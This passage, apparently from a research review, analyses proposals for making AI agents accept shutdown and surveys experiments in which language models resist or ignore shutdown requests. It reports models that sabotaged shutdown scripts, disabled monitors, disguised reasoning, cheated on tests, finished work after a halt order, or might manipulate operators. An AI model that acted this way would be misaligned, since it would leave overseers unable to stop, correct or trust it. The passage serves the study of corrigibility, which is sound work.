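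Causal indifference guarantees full shutdown instructability under only two conditions. Some obedient policy must exist, and the policies that score best under a large penalty must ensure vigilance and be cautious. These conditions are enough because do(H=0) puts a shutdown request into every situation that the policy leads to.

The proofs also show that deterring disobedience takes a larger penalty when requests are rare. The agent is guaranteed to obey once the penalty exceeds twice the largest expected task reward, divided by the probability of an ignored request. Suppose the task is worth at most 10 and a request comes in one run in 1,000. To rule out a policy that ignores every request, utility indifference needs a penalty above 20/0.001 = 20,000. Under causal indifference the request is forced, so the probability is 1 and any penalty above 20 is enough.

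Both results assume vigilance, and that assumption can fail. In Carey and Everitt's earlier example of a manipulated operator, who ends up with −1/4 on average, an agent using either method chooses the manipulation because it raises the agent's task reward even when the request is held fixed. Indifference removes the agent's reason to manipulate people in order to change their request, but the agent may have other reasons to manipulate them.

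### The evidence that an indifferent agent ignores

Carey and Everitt trace causal indifference to a 2016 post by Jessica Taylor, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*, which also describes its main faults. Taylor imagines a button with two invisible mechanisms. One has a tiny probability of stopping the button from going down, and the other has the same probability of pressing it automatically. Otherwise the button works normally. The agent earns its normal reward only when the first mechanism acts and its shutdown reward only when the second does. Pushing or guarding the button makes no difference in either case, so the agent leaves it alone. Before the press, it gathers resources and puts off important decisions until it knows which goal to pursue.

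However, such an agent plans as if the button's state had nothing to do with whether anyone pushes it. Suppose someone offers it a bet that, when a person pushes the button, the agent wins 2 if the button stays up and loses 1 if it goes down. If money is equally useful for both of its goals, the agent values the bet at ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = ½ and accepts. If the button works, the agent loses 1 nearly every time.

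Taylor's second problem is more dangerous. If people push the button and nothing happens, they may try to stop the agent in other ways, such as with bombs. The agent gives great weight to cases where the button has failed, so it has a reason to prevent these attempts in advance, for instance by psychological manipulation. *Corrigibility through stratified indifference and learning* similarly objects that people who have tried and failed to change an AI's goal will panic and try again. The paper suggests that the agent should instead be indifferent between people *choosing* one goal for it and choosing another.

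The agent also fails to use reliable evidence that a request is coming. Suppose a human will press the button if a coin toss lands heads, and won't if it lands tails. The agent sees the result, makes a paperclip or a staple, and then learns whether she presses. It scores 3 for a paperclip followed by a press, 2 for a staple followed by no press, and 0 otherwise. It should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails, for an average of ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 2.5.

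An agent that treats the press as the result of an intervention believes that the coin says nothing about it. If the agent follows the coin, it expects to have made a paperclip in only half the cases where an intervention forces a press, and a staple in only half the cases where one prevents it. It values this policy at

½ × (½ × 3) + ½ × (½ × 2) = 1.25.

The agent values always making a paperclip at ½ × 3 = 1.5, so it ignores the coin and gets 1.5 on average instead of 2.5. A person walking towards the off-switch is the same kind of evidence as the coin. The agent would obey her when she got there, but until then it wouldn't prepare for shutdown any more than it would in an empty room. If she interrupts it halfway through a dangerous step, the shutdown may do harm.

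Taylor and Chris Olah studied a related rule in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*. Here the agent uses the true probability of a press under its own policy but plans as if its actions did not affect that probability. One of their examples offers four actions:

| Action | Does a press follow? | Score without a press | Score with a press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | no | 0 | 10 |
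| Press the button, then shut down | yes | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | yes | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | no | 9 | 0 |

No single action is stable. If the agent always shuts down, nobody presses the button, in which case it would rather have made paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, people press the button, in which case it would rather have shut down. The only stable policy is to do each half the time. The probability of a press is then ½, and the four actions appear to be worth 5, 2.5, 5 and 4.5. The agent leaves the button alone, but its real score is 0 every time, because it shuts down when the button hasn't been pressed and makes paperclips when it has. Destroying the button would have given it a real score of 9.

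### Where to intervene

In *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, Wentworth and Lorell propose an AI with two subagents, each of which assumes one of the two interventions. The first maximises the normal utility under do(button unpressed), and the second maximises a shutdown utility under do(button pressed). If either vetoes an action, the AI takes a default action instead. Each subagent is certain that its own assumption about the button is correct, so they readily agree that whichever turns out to be right will take control afterwards. The second subagent would normally veto creating a helper that could never be stopped.

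The vetoes can block worthwhile actions. One commenter described an investment that loses 1 now and brings in 10 at every later step. Because the second subagent is certain that shutdown comes next, it might count only the loss and veto the investment. The reply was that this depends on how the shutdown utility scores such losses. Similarly, if the default action is to do nothing and the shutdown utility ranks no other action higher, the second subagent will veto everything else. Commenters also pointed out that the AI would lose bets, as in Taylor's post.

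A more serious gap for shutdownability is that neither subagent protects the button. Both act as though something outside the world will set its state, so neither has a reason to stop the AI from removing it. Wentworth and Lorell also accept that the AI would not particularly care if it killed its operators as a side effect. Causal indifference in general has the same limit. Intervening on a variable gives the agent a reason to maintain everything between that variable and the shutdown, but not what comes before the variable. If H is the state of the button, the agent has no reason to keep the button within anyone's reach.

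Another forum proposal therefore intervenes earlier, on whether people *want* to stop the AI. The agent then has a reason to keep every step from the wish to the shutdown working. But it also has a reason to discover people's wishes as early as possible, and one critic argued that it might scare somebody to see whether they reach for the button. The same critic doubted that training could produce such an agent, because a capable system would notice that, in the real world, its actions affect whether people want to stop it.

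### The off-switch game

The third method that Carey and Everitt examined, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, makes the human's utility the agent's goal but leaves the agent uncertain what that utility is, so a request to stop gives it useful information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed this in 2017 with the off-switch game, in which a robot can act at once, do nothing, or defer to a human, who either lets it act or switches it off.

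Suppose the robot believes that an action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. If she knows the action's value and never makes a mistake, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because its objective is to maximize value to her, and she knows more than it does about the action's value.

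Now suppose she makes the wrong choice with probability e. Deferring is worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e,

which falls to 2 when e = 0.4. If she errs more often than that, the robot does better by her own standards if it doesn't let her decide.

More generally, let q be the probability, above one half, that the robot gives to the action being good. Acting is worth 20q − 10 and deferring is worth 10q − 10e, so the robot defers only if

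e < 1 − q.

The robot defers to a person as long as it thinks she is less likely to be wrong than it is. For example, a robot that is 99 per cent sure will override a person who errs 2 per cent of the time.

This method therefore aims at shutdown alignment rather than obedience. Carey and Everitt prove that it achieves alignment if four conditions hold: the agent can work out the human's values from its observations, it controls whether it shuts down, it knows what the human knows, and the human never asks for shutdown unnecessarily.

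### When the robot stops deferring

The 99 per cent in the last example could be wrong. Carey argued in 2018 that an agent with an inaccurate prior (the beliefs it starts with) can ignore instructions meant to correct it. In a later example by Carey and Everitt, an operator prefers one of three options, and the agent can manipulate her before she reports her preference. The agent thinks manipulation probably shifts her report by one place, so it manipulates her and shifts the report back. An honest, obedient agent would get her 2/3 whether or not this belief is right, because it doesn't rely on a theory of how she makes mistakes. The manipulating agent gets her more than 2/3 if it is right. If manipulation doesn't affect her report, the agent's correction always picks the wrong option and she gets −2/3, which is worse than shutdown.

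In 2025, the philosopher Sven Neth gave two further reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning in the way the game assumes, and even if it does, it might not be certain that deferring will teach it what people prefer.

The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant, an assumption Garber and colleagues dropped in a "partially observable" version. If the robot has seen that an action is safe and the human has not, she may stop it if the robot waits for her, and the robot's knowledge would go unused. According to the summary in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, giving the human *more* information can make the robot less inclined to wait, because waiting is itself a signal to her and what she already knows affects how useful that signal is.

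*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) adds a first step in which the robot learns the human's utility from a record of her choices. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the robot will leave its off-switch alone only if it represents its own uncertainty about her utility. The formula above suggests that this is because a robot that relies on a single best guess acts as if q were 1, so any error rate above zero ends its deference.

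In a second paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), Benavoli and colleagues consider people who cannot compare two options. Developers often train language models on people's choices between pairs of answers, without letting them say "neither". Someone who has to choose between incomparable answers may pick differently each time and so look irrational. A robot that treated these reversals as errors would estimate the person's error rate at up to one half, which is past the point where the robot in the example stops deferring. Benavoli and colleagues therefore want robots to allow for incomplete preferences in people. Thornley's POST also uses incomplete preferences, but they are the agent's.

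The paper also proposes a remedy for shutdown itself. If the robot's objective adds the value of the task to a value for shutting down that ignores the human's instruction, the robot will want either to stop or to continue whatever she says. The value of shutting down must therefore depend on her instruction, and after she says "shut down", no amount of task reward must outweigh it. The word "non-Archimedean" in the title refers to this absolute priority. The robot's obedience then doesn't depend on inferring that obeying is best for her, so a low opinion of her judgement gives it no reason to ignore her.

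### Rewarding an agent as if it had refused

Rubi Hudson's method in *Corrigibility Transformation* obtains obedience without asking the agent to learn anyone's values. It starts from an ordinary goal G and gives the agent an extra choice with every action: to accept any shutdown request or other update that arrives (i=1), or to reject it at no cost (i=0). The transformed reward is

R_C(s, aᵢ) = Q_G(s, a₀) + δ·[i = 1].

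The term Q_G(s, a₀) is the total future reward the agent predicts under the original goal if it takes action a and rejects requests. The last term is a small bonus δ for accepting them. The agent gets this reward as soon as it chooses and maximises only the present step's reward, so it has no reason to protect its goal for later.

An example is the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, where the agent can disable the interruptions by taking a detour. The table uses the grid's scores, adds the option of rejecting an interruption, and sets δ = 1.

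| Action | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Direct route, reject requests | 42 | 42 |
| Direct route, accept requests | −29 | 43 |
| Disable the interruptions, reject requests | 38 | 38 |
| Disable the interruptions, accept requests | 38 | 39 |

Under the original goal, the agent scores highest by refusing requests, or by taking the detour if the designer forbids refusal. Under the transformed goal, it scores highest by taking the direct route and accepting any requests. Because the transformed goal scores the agent as though it could always refuse without penalty, the agent gains nothing by taking the detour to prevent a request.

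Hudson calls a goal "corrigible" if guaranteeing that it would survive all requested updates never changes which actions are best. The transformation provably produces such a goal from nearly any other, as long as the original goal assigns no value to its own survival. Until a request arrives, the agent earns as much of the original reward as it would have without the transformation.

The method addresses only obedience among Carey and Everitt's three conditions, and the basic version doesn't fully secure it. If a helper without an off-switch does the task slightly better, Q_G is higher for starting it, so the agent will start it. An extended version subtracts a penalty larger than any possible gain whenever the agent creates a helper that doesn't accept requests. This requires the designer to know which actions create such helpers, and Hudson leaves that problem open. The agent also avoids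 preventing requests only when preventing them has some disadvantage, so it will still press the disabling button if its best route happens to cross it.

Hudson tested the idea on three language models by describing the transformed goal in the prompt. The models were given coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, and were told that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. When they could disable the monitor, they did so 73 per cent of the time under the ordinary goal and 1 per cent under the transformed goal. Attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to 0.1 per cent. But the models still cheated in 92 per cent of cases under the transformed goal, compared with 87 per cent under the ordinary goal. The transformation was designed to make models accept correction without changing the behaviour that needs correcting.

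### Ranking obedience above the task

Aran Nayebi's design in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives shutdown priority over the task, as Benavoli and colleagues recommend, but uses ordinary finite numbers. The agent maximises a weighted sum of five scores,

U = α₁U₁ + α₂U₂ + α₃U₃ + α₄U₄ + α₅U₅,

with the weights in decreasing order. The scores reward the agent for

1. waiting for human approval before acting;
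2. keeping the off-switch working;
3. saying only true things;
4. avoiding irreversible effects;
5. doing the task.

The task score must have a limit B, because otherwise a valuable enough task could outweigh everything else. Let B be 10, and suppose any irreversible step incurs the full impact penalty of 1. The weights 43, 30, 22, 21 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first component and acting without approval scores −1, which changes the weighted total by 2 × 43 = 86. Lying or telling the truth can change the total by 2 × 22 = 44, irreversible effects by 21 and the task by 2 × 10 = 20. Together these changes can reach only 85, which is less than the 86 lost by acting without approval. The second component can't offset that loss either, because in this model acting without approval means disabling the switch.

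The agent therefore defers whatever it believes about the human. It waits even for a person who often makes mistakes or knows less than it does, whereas a robot in the off-switch game may stop deferring in these cases.

Nayebi proves that the design is obedient in a single round but has to assume vigilance and caution to show that it benefits the human. The truthfulness score helps only partly with vigilance, because it is +1 if every sentence the agent utters is true. An agent that says nothing also earns +1, so it could hide its work without lying.

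As stated, the theorem's guarantee for longer runs covers only agents that value the next step at less than a ninth of the present one. It requires each of three safety margins to exceed 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and M = α₁ + α₂ + α₃ + α₄ + Bα₅. One of these margins is always less than α₄, and M is more than 4α₄ because α₄ is the smallest of the first four weights. The requirement can therefore hold only if 8γ/(1 − γ) < 1, which means that γ is less than 1/9. Hudson's agent also looks only at the present step, but its reward for that step includes a prediction of the long-term results.

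### Making the definition itself a constraint

Carey and Everitt's algorithm chooses the policy with the highest expected reward E[R] among those that are obedient, ensure vigilance and are cautious. These three conditions define shutdown instructability, so if any policy meets them all, the algorithm returns one that is shutdown instructable. The designer can choose any reward R.

The difficulty is that someone has to calculate the constraints. Take the four policies from the opening illustration, where one task in five is harmful, and let R be 1 for every task the agent finishes, harmful or not. On average, the two policies that hide the work earn 1, "show and obey" earns 0.8, and quitting earns 0. If a harmful task does the human 10 units of harm, both hiding policies break a constraint, and the algorithm correctly picks "show and obey".

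But suppose the designer mistakenly enters a cost of 3. Letting a hidden task continue then appears to be worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 to the human, so "hide and obey" seems to satisfy vigilance. The algorithm picks "hide and obey" because that finishes more tasks, but the human actually gets −1.2. In this example, the algorithm protects her only if the designer knows that a harmful task costs her more than 4.

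Two of the algorithm's three constraints depend on the human's utility function, so the algorithm is circular in the same way that Carey and Everitt acknowledge their definition is.

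## Can anyone test whether a system meets a definition?

A proof that some objective produces obedience applies only to an agent that maximises that objective. Developers of language models don't know what, if anything, their models maximise, so they have to test how the models behave. The definitions require different kinds of evidence.

### What data each definition needs

| Definition | What a tester has to do |
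|---|---|
| Eventual shutdown | log ordinary runs until they end |
| On-distribution obedience | log ordinary runs and check what follows each request |
| Safe interruptibility | train an agent with interruptions and compare its policy with the best one for a world without them |
| Obedience | insert requests and see whether the system stops |
| Vigilance | see whether people ask for shutdown when they should, knowing what each outcome is worth to them |
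| Caution | force shutdowns, or model them, knowing what the results are worth |
| POST | offer choices between short runs and long ones |

A tester can learn how a system responds to shutdown requests faster by inserting requests than by reading ordinary logs. If people ask for shutdown in one run in 100, the tester needs logs from about 30,000 runs to see 300 requests, all from situations in which somebody had a reason to ask. Inserting 300 requests takes only 300 runs, and the tester can include situations in which nobody would have asked. Choosing the moments at random also rules out hidden common causes of the requests and the system's behavior, which can mislead a tester who relies on logs.

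### Inserting requests into recorded work

To build ShutdownMod, released in October 2026, Biyani and colleagues took 50 tasks from each of three collections. SWE-bench Verified contains bugs to fix in real software, Terminal-Bench 2 contains jobs to do by typing commands, and SWE-chat contains recordings of developers working with a coding assistant. The researchers cut the recording of each task at ten points and inserted six different requests at each point, which gave 63,000 trials across seven models.

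One request was a plain instruction to stop. The others were an emergency halt ordered by a human overseer, a production failure that needed the computing resources, a scheduled shutdown, a cancelled task and a warning that the token budget had nearly run out.

A model that receives a sudden order to stop may treat it as a possible forgery. The researchers therefore signed each order cryptographically and told the model how to recognise the trusted operator's key. The model could stop, postpone, refuse or request a signature check. Stopping without a check counted as compliance.

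The table gives the percentage of non-compliant replies in each collection. The last two columns give the percentage of Terminal-Bench replies in which the system chose to stop, with the signature check and, in a smaller set of runs, without it.

| Model | Non-compliant, SWE-bench | Non-compliant, Terminal-Bench | Non-compliant, SWE-chat | Stopped, with check | Stopped, no check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
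| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.9 | 11.7 | 6.1 | 73.9 | 52.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3.6 | 8.5 | 1.7 | 71.5 | 93.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.3 | 3.9 | 1.8 | 94.1 | 70.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 98.8 | 96.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 99.4 | 92.7 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.03 | 0.3 | 0 | 99.7 | 96.3 |
| Fable 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 93.9 | 77.0 |

The non-compliance figures leave out replies that neither stopped nor did any work, such as empty or badly formatted ones. Fable 5 has no non-compliant replies on Terminal-Bench, yet it stopped in only 93.9 per cent of trials. The stop rate is the better estimate of obedience, because obedience requires the system to stop.

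The stop rate also changes the comparison between runs with and without the signature check. Biyani and colleagues report that removing the check raised non-compliance for every model on at least one benchmark, but in the runs without it they counted replies with no decision as failures. Qwen, Kimi and Fable 5 still stopped much more often with the check on Terminal-Bench, but DeepSeek stopped much less often, perhaps because the more complicated reply format was easier to get wrong.

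### Why models did not stop, and when

Biyani and colleagues used another AI model to sort non-compliant replies by the reason given. In 39 per cent of these replies on Terminal-Bench, the model called the request suspicious, though it had rarely used the signature check. In another 22 per cent it gave priority to the task, and in 24 per cent it gave no reason. On SWE-bench, about half of the non-compliant replies contained no reason, and in 14 per cent the model said the work was nearly finished. Kimi treated one budget warning as a reason to apply its fix quickly.

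Models did not always comply, even after a check confirmed that the shutdown request was genuine. On SWE-chat, 61 per cent of the non-compliant replies came after the check had confirmed the signature. In 19 per cent of the non-compliant SWE-chat replies, the model accepted the shutdown but chose the action for postponing it, possibly by mistake. Biyani and colleagues caution that a model's stated reasons do not establish its motives.

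The timing of the request also mattered, and its effect varied by model. On Terminal-Bench, Qwen's non-compliance fell from 21.6 per cent in the first tenth of a recording to 2.9 per cent in the last. On SWE-bench, DeepSeek's rose from 1.6 to 6.1 per cent. A test that always interrupted at the halfway point would have shown neither trend.

### Whether the tests looked like tests

A model that recognises a test might obey only during the test. Biyani and colleagues asked two other models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, to judge how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. With the shutdown exchange included, the average score was 0.95 for SWE-bench, 0.98 for Terminal-Bench and 0.79 for SWE-chat. Including the exchange had raised the SWE-chat score from 0.43.

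The SWE-chat tests scored 0.79, and the same judges gave real deployment transcripts an average of 0.81. By this measure, the tests look about as much like evaluations as ordinary use does. The scores reflect only the judges' impressions, so we can't tell from them whether the tested models recognised the test.

### What ShutdownMod estimates

On the two benchmarks, each model continued a recording of its own earlier work, so the cut-off points sample situations that its own policy leads to. Inserting the request to stop corresponds to do(H=0), and the share of trials in which the model stops estimates P(S=0 | do(H=0)) over those situations.

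On SWE-chat, every model continued the same recordings, which a different model may have produced, so the tested model might never have reached those situations itself. The results are therefore more relevant to the wider rule, "after any request, stop", which also covers histories that the policy would not bring about.

Even on the benchmarks, the estimate is imperfect. The researchers added both the request and instructions about shutdown, so their intervention changed more than H. They also recorded the model's decision, D₂, instead of the shutdown event, S. The test blocked task commands, and the model's choice to stop did not shut down any process. An agent that chose to stop would have passed even if it had left a copy of itself on another server.

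The test also leaves out ways of stopping a system that don't depend on the model's reply. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a paper on the governance of AI agents, distinguishes the model from the ordinary software that runs it. People can stop that software by revoking a credential or cutting a connection. A full test of obedience would also check that the agent has left these methods working.

ShutdownMod does not measure vigilance. Biyani and colleagues point out that an agent could manipulate its operator into never requesting shutdown and still score as fully compliant. The "hide and obey" agent from the earlier illustration would get a perfect score. To test vigilance, a researcher would need to watch real operators during tasks whose harm the researcher already knew.

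The test also doesn't check for caution, because nobody measures what happens after the agent stops. The payroll agent would pass. A company could learn more by rehearsing a shutdown on a copy of its payroll system.

The tests were also limited to software engineering tasks, and the only goals at stake were those in the prompt. Biyani and colleagues suggest that an agent that had acquired harmful goals of its own in training might resist shutdown more.

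### Models that could interfere with the shutdown

An earlier experiment let models affect the shutdown itself. Thorstad reports that Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models a list of maths problems. Partway through, they told each model that requesting the next problem would start a script to shut it down. They counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, all from 2025, resisted between 88 and 95 per cent of the time.

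Clearer instructions greatly reduced resistance. When the prompt told models to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0 per cent in GPT-5 and 2 per cent in o3, but only to 72 per cent in Grok 4. Adding that they should comply even if shutdown interfered with the task left Grok 4 at 67 per cent. Telling it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction lowered the rate to 2 per cent. *The Law of Stop* cites a higher maximum from the same research, 97 per cent despite an explicit instruction to allow shutdown. That figure probably comes from a different version of the prompt.

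Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), of DeepMind's interpretability team, then tried to find out why models resisted shutdown. They ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of runs when it wasn't instructed to allow shutdown, and in 84 per cent when it was. When the researchers also told the models that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs, and o3 and o4-mini complied in all 500 runs each.

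Thorstad adds that resistance also vanished when models learned the reason for the shutdown, which was that a more capable system would replace them. The researchers added this threat to the already clarified instructions to test whether higher stakes would bring resistance back. It didn't, but because the instructions were already clear, the results don't show that giving a reason is enough to prevent resistance.

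They concluded that ambiguous instructions explained the resistance better than a drive to survive. All three models also complied every time the shutdown came after the task was finished. Critics replied that resisting shutdown to finish a task is the behaviour that worries them, whatever the motive. Obedience does not depend on motive, so the dispute does not affect whether a model meets that definition.

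The original experiment and the follow-up both provide evidence about obedience, but only in the runs where the model was told to allow shutdown. In the other runs, the model received a notice that a shutdown was coming, and whether that counts as a request is debatable. Unlike ShutdownMod, these tests could detect an agent that prevents the shutdown event. However, they covered only one kind of situation, and the follow-up did not include Grok 4, the model that clearer instructions had helped least.

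Thorstad argues that the results give little support to fears of a catastrophe. Nothing in the task would have done serious harm, most of the remaining resistance came from one of the thirteen models, and it is risky to generalise from a single study of a single task. These are good reasons to doubt a prediction about catastrophes, but Grok 4 still fails the definition of obedience, since ignoring one request is enough to fail it.

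### Live agents that finish first

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026) reports a test in which researchers sent a halt instruction to agents partway through checking the health of a computer system. The agents did not stop in any of 40 runs with two OpenAI models. They carried out about 2.5 more commands on average, nearly all of the remaining work. Some noticed the instruction, finished anyway and mentioned it in their summary, occasionally with an apology. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80 per cent of runs on the same equipment.

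These agents satisfy eventual shutdown because their runs end soon after the halt. They fail obedience if S=0 means stopping before the next command, but some might pass with a deadline of five commands. The delay hardly matters for a health check, but two or three more commands could be too many if an agent is deleting files.

GPT-5.6-Sol, by contrast, stopped in nearly every ShutdownMod trial. The results may differ partly because the tests used different OpenAI models. The method probably matters too, because ShutdownMod tells a model in advance how to respond to a shutdown request and names stopping as one of its options.

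### How much zero failures prove

Suppose a system ignores requests at an unknown rate p. The chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95 per cent upper bound on p is the value at which this chance falls to 0.05:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

For 300 trials without a failure, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01. A tester can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 1 per cent. A system with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 63 per cent chance of ignoring at least one of 100 independent requests. Lowering the bound to one in a million takes about three million trials, and no finite number of trials lowers it to zero.

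Real trials are rarely independent. Grok 4.6 had no non-compliant replies in 3,000 SWE-bench trials, which would give an upper bound of 0.1 per cent on its non-compliance rate if the trials were independent. But they consisted of 60 trials on each of 50 tasks. If the model always responded the same way within a task, there would be only 50 independent observations, and the bound would be 5.8 per cent. Biyani and colleagues resampled whole tasks to allow for this, but that method gives an interval of exactly zero when there are no failures, which they warn does not establish zero risk.

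The bound also applies only to the situations the tester sampled. In another test, Biyani and colleagues gave 19 models an unsigned instruction to stop during 50 SWE-bench tasks. Seven of them, including Fable 5, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, stopped every time. On Terminal-Bench, the same unsigned instruction failed to stop Fable 5 in 28 per cent of trials and GPT-5.6-Sol in 14 per cent. The reply formats also differed, so the tasks may not explain the whole gap, but nobody could have predicted the gap from the 50 successes. Gunter and colleagues' stability theorems could in principle extend a result to slightly different conditions, though for language models the permitted change may be tiny.

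### Why no procedure works for every agent

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proves that no general method can decide from an agent's code whether the agent has any chance, at any time, of violating corrigibility. Reading code therefore doesn't always avoid the limits of sampling. Nayebi considers this problem because an attacker could overwrite the safety goals that his own design keeps fixed, and an inspector would then have to check an arbitrary agent.

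The proof uses the halting problem, which is the problem of determining whether a given computer program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this correctly for every program.

1. Suppose that some checker could always tell whether an agent will ever violate corrigibility.
2. Take any program P. Build an agent that runs P internally and does nothing else unless P finishes, in which case it disables its off-switch.
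3. This agent violates corrigibility if and only if P finishes.
4. The checker could therefore decide whether any program finishes, which is impossible. So there is no such checker.

The theorem shows that no single method works for all agents. Someone could still prove that a particular agent is safe, and this is easy for an agent whose only possible action is to shut down. Because a real computer has finite memory, an exhaustive search could in principle settle any single case, but there are far too many possible states to search in practice.

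Confirming that an agent will never disable its switch is harder than confirming that it will. A faithful simulation eventually shows the agent disabling the switch if it is going to, but otherwise the simulation keeps running, and the inspector can't tell whether a violation is still to come. Nayebi extends the result to agents that can consult the output of an oversight scheme, such as a debate between AI systems. A more powerful scheme doesn't solve the problem if the agents can use it too.

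He concludes that overseers must restrict the kinds of agent they allow, accept statistical guarantees, or combine incentives with detection and response. He expects few people to accept the first option.

### Certifying a limited number of steps

The problem becomes manageable if the inspector asks only about the first H steps. If neither the agent nor its environment involves chance, one simulation of H steps gives a definite answer. Otherwise, the inspector can run many simulations and count the violations. Nayebi shows that the running time grows only moderately with the length of the agent's description, and that the inspector can add random noise to protect private data. He considers such checks practical for the thousands of tokens that current safety tests cover.

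The printed result claims more than its test can establish. It defines a safe agent as one with probability 0 of a violation within H steps, but the test returns "safe" whenever the estimated probability is below 1/4. An agent that disables its off-switch in one run in ten would nearly always pass, given enough simulations. A stricter threshold would catch that agent, but sampling still can't distinguish a probability of 0 from a very small one. The inspector can certify only a bound like the one for 300 trials, and only for H steps in the simulated environment.

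The choice of H matters as much as the number of simulations. The agent in the halting proof looks harmless while P is running, so it passes every check that ends before P halts.
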